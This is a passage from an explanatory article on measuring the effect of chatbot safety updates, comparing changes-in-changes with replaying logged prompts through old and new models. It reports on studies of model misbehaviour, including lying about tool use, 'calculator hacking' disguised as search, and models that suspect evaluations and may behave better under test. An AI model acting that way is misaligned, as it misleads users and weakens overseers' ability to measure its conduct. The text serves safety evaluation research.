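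Methods can also agree because they share an error. Hounyo tested several of them on the National Supported Work programme, which gave subsidised jobs to disadvantaged Americans in the 1970s. The programme chose participants at random from eligible applicants, so its effect is known. Among the 185 men studied, it raised the share with any earnings in 1978 by 11 percentage points. Hounyo then replaced the experiment's control group with men from two national surveys. Changes-in-changes gave effects of 41 and 51 points, and historical transport gave a range of 38 to 49 points.

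The programme had admitted people who were out of work. In 1975, 60% of the participants had no earnings, compared with 11% of the men in the larger survey. Many participants would have found work again without the programme, but both methods' estimates counted their recovery as part of its effect. Hounyo's check for impossible distributions flagged the smaller survey (p = 0.013) but not the larger one (p = 0.84).

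A developer would create the same problem by releasing an update first to accounts flagged for harmful conversations in the previous month. Some of those users were having an unusually bad month, and their scores would have fallen even without the update. The developer can avoid this error by choosing accounts by country or another stable characteristic, or by replaying the same prompts through the old model so that both versions answer the same requests.

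## Replaying prompts through the old model as an alternative and a check

A developer can take the prompts that users wrote after an update, send them to the old model and score the replies. The scores show how the old model would have answered the same requests, without a comparison group or assumptions about latent risk. Economists studying a job-training programme have no equivalent, because they can never observe what participants would have earned without it. Replaying prompts still reveals only part of the counterfactual, since some users might have written different prompts without the update.

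Even a randomized experiment generally cannot identify the distribution of individual effects, according to *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016). Replay also gives the analyst both models' replies to the same prompt, which can help find prompts on which the update made things worse. The analyst needs many replies per prompt from each model to separate real changes from chance. Suppose every prompt has a 10% chance of a harmful reply from either model. If each model answers once, about 9% of prompts will go from a harmless reply to a harmful one and about 9% will go the other way, even though the update changed nothing.

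### How to run a replay

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from the treated group's conversations after the update. Keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message, and delete the rest.
2. Have the old model write the next reply, using the filters, tools and system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) that users would have had without the update.
3. Have the new model answer the same messages in the same replay environment.
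4. Score both sets of replies with one fixed grader that doesn't know which model wrote them.
5. Compare the two distributions at each rank.

The third step is needed even though the new model has already answered these messages in live use. A replay never reproduces the live service exactly, and any difference between the two would look like an effect of the update. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares replayed replies with other replayed replies for this reason.

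A replay should hold fixed whatever the update left unchanged. If the developer changed only the model, both models should run behind the same filters, but if it added a filter, the old model should run without it. According to the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI left the safeguards around the model out of its replay, so it expected fewer violations in live use. Such a replay would show no effect from a new filter, even if the filter worked well. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran each model with its own system prompt, so the measured difference includes the effect of any change to the prompt.

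Preparing the logs can also distort the scores. OpenAI suspects that removing personal details from conversations caused false positives for "fabricated facts", and that the effect may have differed between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. Running both models on the same prompts would not remove this error.

Replaying later messages in a conversation may make the two models look more alike than they are, because after the update the earlier replies came from the new model. If the new model refused a request and the user tried again, the old model's input will include that refusal, which may make it more likely to refuse too. First messages don't have this problem, so the analyst should report results for them separately.

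### OpenAI's test of replay as a forecast

The most thorough published test of replay had new models answer old prompts, the reverse of the method here. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used replay at OpenAI to forecast how often a model would misbehave after release, then checked the forecasts against live conversations.

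They analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in their "Thinking" versions. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts covered 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as hate or unsafe replies about self-harm, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as lying about tool use. A grader model labelled the last reply in each conversation.

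Williams and colleagues compared replay with two simpler forecasts. One, which covered nine categories of harmful content, used OpenAI's tests on hard prompts that had drawn bad replies from earlier models. The other assumed each rate would stay the same as under the previous model.

Replay was good at predicting the direction of large changes. Over three releases, 13 of the rates that could be forecast with both replay and the hard prompts changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay gave the right direction for 12 of them (92%), and the hard prompts for 7 (54%). With the remaining categories included, replay was right for 84% of the large changes. Thirteen cases are not many, and three of the hard prompts' six misses were for extremism, where none of the models had failed on the hard prompts, so there was no basis for predicting a change. When Williams and colleagues also included small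 changes, the scores were closer, with replay right for 20 of 27 and the hard prompts for 16.

Forecasts of the rates themselves were less reliable. The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Category | GPT-5.2 in live use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in live use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
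| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do sums while presenting this as a search. The forecast for this behavior was too low by a factor of 21. Forecasts were also too low for 8 of the 11 kinds of harmful content.

The study found no evidence that replay was more accurate overall than assuming no change (p = 0.66). Replay gave the better forecast for 11 of the 20 categories: 8 of the 11 whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. A developer can't use this pattern to decide when to trust replay, because it doesn't know before the release how much each rate will change. Still, replay can reveal a problem in advance, which a forecast of no change never can. For example, it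 correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple.

Replay also forecast rates more accurately than the hard prompts did, in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues do not regard this result as confirmatory. They registered their first forecasts before GPT-5.4's release, then improved the replay software and filed new forecasts in April 2026, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they found and corrected an error in the hard-prompt forecasts, but the correction made the hard prompts look better, not replay.

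OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the median forecast across all the releases was off by a factor of 1.5. An update that cut the rate of harmful outputs by a third would change it by the same factor. A developer should therefore not judge an update of that size by comparing replayed scores from one model with live scores from the other.

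### Changed prompts or an imperfect replay

A forecast can be wrong because users' prompts have changed or because the replay environment differs from the live service. Williams and colleagues separated these two errors by also running GPT-5.4 on prompts from its own deployment. Write r(5.4 → 5.2) for the rate of misbehaviour when GPT-5.4 answers prompts that users sent to GPT-5.2, and r(5.4) for its rate in live use. Then

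r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)].

The first ratio on the right measures the effect of the change in prompts, because it compares the same model in the same environment on two sets of prompts. The second measures the error from the environment, because it compares replay with live use on prompts from the same deployment. If one ratio is above 1 and the other below, the two errors partly cancel.

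The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was generating the replies with different software from the live service, which they have since corrected.

This is the closest thing to a published measurement of how fast latent risk changes in chatbot traffic. The GPT-5.2 prompts date from December 2025 and January 2026 and the GPT-5.4 prompts from March, so the midpoints of the two periods are about ten weeks apart. Changes in the prompts did not alter the measured rate by more than a factor of about 2.5 in any category. Some of the change is probably noise, because the rarest categories had only a handful of cases. Some may also come from the earlier replies in each conversation, which different models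 wrote.

Prompt shift between close releases therefore seems limited but too large to ignore. If an update halved the rate of harmful replies while riskier prompts multiplied it by 2.5, the observed rate would rise by a quarter. The study doesn't show whether prompts changed in the same way across user groups, which matters most for changes-in-changes.

Rates also varied even while the model stayed the same. For the median category, they varied more within one deployment than from one model to the next, though the biggest changes occurred between models. Changes to the system prompt during a deployment may explain part of this. Williams and colleagues conclude that a forecast should probably use the most recent prompts, rather than prompts from the whole previous deployment as theirs did.

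OpenAI's replays have since become more accurate, at least for harmful content. For the GPT-5.6 system card, the company replayed GPT-5.5 on its own prompts and compared the results with live use. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour such as dishonesty. To see which errors could be due to chance, OpenAI used a formula based on the number of flagged replies in each sample, k₁ and k₂. If the true rates are equal, the larger estimated rate will be less than

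exp(1.645 × √(1/k₁ + 1/k₂))

times the smaller one about 90% of the time. With 20 flagged replies in each of two equally large samples, this factor is about 1.7. Most of the errors for harmful content were within the range expected from chance, but several of those for misaligned behaviour were not.

OpenAI could not check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5, because it had since changed the replay software. A developer that wants to check a forecast later should keep a working copy of the software that produced it.

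### Replay with public prompts

Outside researchers don't have a company's recent logs, but they can replay the public WildChat conversations. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each answer 100,000 of them. The WildChat estimates differed from the live ChatGPT rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private prompts. The WildChat estimates were surprisingly close given that the prompts were two or three years old.

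The public prompts were less useful for comparing models, which is what someone judging an update needs to do. Comparisons based on them were right about which of two models had the lower rate in 63.9% of cases, so an outsider would be wrong about the direction of a change more than a third of the time.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. About 95% of the estimates were within a factor of 11 of the live rate. That is precise enough to tell common failures from very rare ones, but not nearly enough to measure the effect of most updates. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely tied to tools and long tasks, which hardly occur in WildChat. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting.

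Sheahan and Carroll ran the models with ChatGPT's full set of safeguards, but outsiders using the API may get different ones. Outsiders also usually can't see a model's private reasoning, which the graders used to detect dishonesty. Hiding this reasoning from the graders increased the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, and the estimates for concealed uncertainty worsened most.

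An outsider could still run the old and new versions on the same public prompts while the API offers both. Differences in the replies would come from the models, not from a change in users. The result would describe the update's effect on the kinds of prompts people wrote in 2023 and 2024, and rare harms would remain hard to measure. If 10 of 100,000 replies from the old version and 5 of 100,000 from the new one were harmful, the measured rate would have halved, but by OpenAI's formula, chance alone could explain a difference of up to about 2.5-fold.

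### What replay misses

Most replays cover a single reply. They don't show how the user would have responded to the old model, or whether the conversation would have become more harmful over the next twenty messages. OpenAI found that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve its forecasts, but the experiments were preliminary and its graders were looking for problems in one reply. Simulating several turns might still improve forecasts of harms that build up slowly, such as emotional reliance.

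A developer can have another model play the user and react to each reply, as OpenAI does in its tests on mental health and self-harm. In these tests, the share of acceptable replies about mental health rose from 82.0% for GPT-5.5 to 99.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while the share for self-harm fell from 86.8% to 85.6%. OpenAI designed the simulated users to be difficult, so the figures don't estimate rates in live use.

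Replay is also harder when the model uses tools. A coding agent may read files, change them and contact other services, and those files and services will have changed by the time of the replay. Letting an old or unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the developer is trying to measure. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model imitate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, using a judge model to pick the real session from a pair of one real and one replayed. When the imitating model had no extra information, the judge mistook the replay for the real session 11.6% of the time. When it could use the original session, a copy of the code from that date, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

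A model may behave differently if it suspects a test. Replay seems to avoid this problem for ordinary chats. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with nearly all of those from conventional evaluations. The results for coding are less reassuring. In the Codex comparison of GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI found signs in the models' reasoning that they suspected an evaluation in 9.6% of Astra's replays and 2.8% of Sol's, compared with 0.76% of the original sessions, which came from several models. Astra received 34 flags for severe misbehaviour in 54,218 tasks, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. This gap is too large to be due to chance, but it could exaggerate the improvement if Astra behaved better because it suspected a test more often. The gap was about the same, at 57%, when OpenAI excluded tasks where either model voiced such a suspicion,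 but this check would miss suspicions that a model never expressed.

The old model must also still be available, along with its filters, tools and system prompt. Outsiders lose access when the developer removes a version from the API. The developer can keep the model longer, but may not have kept the surrounding software working.

Finally, replay requires the text of the conversations. OpenAI's ChatGPT study included only users who let the company use their data to improve its models, and it left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with file attachments. People with something sensitive to discuss may be especially likely to use a temporary chat or refuse permission, so the replayed sample could miss some of the most harmful conversations. Very rare failures are hard to measure even with complete logs. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviour that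 occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

### When changes-in-changes is still needed

Replay is the better method if the developer wants to know how the new model's replies to a given set of prompts differ from the old model's, and can reproduce the old service well. Changes-in-changes is more useful for estimating the update's total effect on live conversations, including what happens in later turns and how users adapt or leave. It also suits safety measures that work by changing what people do, such as a reminder to take a break or a limit on the length of conversations. It requires only scores, so a developer that graded conversations as they happened and then deleted the text can still use it.

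Together, the two methods can show how much of an effect comes from a change in the prompts. In the main example, changes-in-changes predicts a mean score of 15 for the treated group without the update, and the observed mean is 12. Suppose the old model would have averaged 14 on the prompts that users actually sent after the update. If both estimates are right, the total effect of −3 consists of −2 from safer replies to the same prompts and −1 from a change in the prompts. The −1 is the difference between the two estimates, so it also includes any errors in them, and an analyst should check them against each other before interpreting it.

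### Checking the counterfactual distribution

Hounyo's check against the National Supported Work experiment follows LaLonde's pioneering 1986 comparison, which *Confidence Corridors for Multivariate Generalized Quantile Regression* (2014) describes. Replay allows a similar check for a safety update. The analyst replays a random sample of the treated group's later prompts through the old model and compares the resulting scores with the predicted distribution at each rank.

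The analyst first has to use the comparison group to correct for the replay environment's error. That group's users still have the old model, so replaying their later prompts through it should reproduce their live scores. Suppose the live scores are spread evenly from 0 to 60, as in the main example, but the replayed scores are spread evenly from 0 to 54. The environment then lowers every score by a tenth, and the analyst can correct for this by matching replayed scores to live scores at the same rank. If the treated group's replayed scores run from 0 to 27, the corrected range is 0 to 30, which matches the changes-in-changes prediction.

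Without the correction, replay would have put the treated group's 90th percentile at 24.3 instead of 27. The observed score was 21.6, so the update's effect at that rank would have appeared to be −2.7 when it was −5.4. The correction assumes the environment distorts scores the same way for both groups, which may be wrong if one group uses tools much more than the other.

Now suppose that the methods agree for most of the distribution but not at the top:

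| Rank | Predicted by changes-in-changes | Old model replayed (corrected) | New model in live use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 15 | 15 | 12 |
| 90th percentile | 27 | 27 | 21.6 |
| 99th percentile | 29.7 | 38 | 31 |

The update raised the 99th percentile by 1.3 points according to changes-in-changes, but lowered it by 7 points according to replay. The estimates could differ this way if a new kind of risky request appeared in the treated group for reasons unrelated to the update. Changes-in-changes can't account for such requests if they are missing from the comparison group, but the replay includes them. In that case, the replay estimate is right and the update helped.

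The other possibility is that users wrote these requests because of the update, for instance to get around a new filter. Users would not have sent them otherwise, so the old model's scores on them don't belong in the counterfactual, and the changes-in-changes estimate may be right. To decide between the two explanations, the analyst can read the conversations behind the highest replayed scores and check whether such requests were already spreading before the release.

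Agreement between the methods is stronger evidence than a placebo test on earlier months, because the replayed prompts come from the period after the update. Agreement is not conclusive, since an unrelated rise in risky prompts and a fall caused by the update could cancel out in the replay. The grader could also make the same mistake in both estimates.

To judge whether a gap is larger than chance would produce, the analyst can bootstrap the whole comparison, including the replayed samples and the correction, and compute a uniform confidence band for the gaps. As before, the bootstrap should resample users rather than messages. A check at the 99th percentile requires many prompts. Replaying five times as many prompts helps more than generating five replies to each one, because replies to the same prompt tend to get similar scores.

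Replaying more of the prompts that look dangerous can reduce the number of replays needed. Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of sampling for rare failures, with a correction for the unequal chances of selection. Suppose a classifier flags 2% of prompts as risky, and the analyst has the budget for 5,000 replays. A simple random sample would include about 100 flagged prompts. The analyst could instead draw 2,500 flagged prompts and 2,500 others, then restore the original mix by giving each flagged prompt a weight of 0.04 and each of the others a weight of 1.96. This measures the top of the distribution more precisely, as long as most severe replies come from flagged prompts. A severe reply to an unflagged prompt would count 49 times as much as one to a flagged prompt, so a few such replies could make the estimate less precise than one from a simple random sample.
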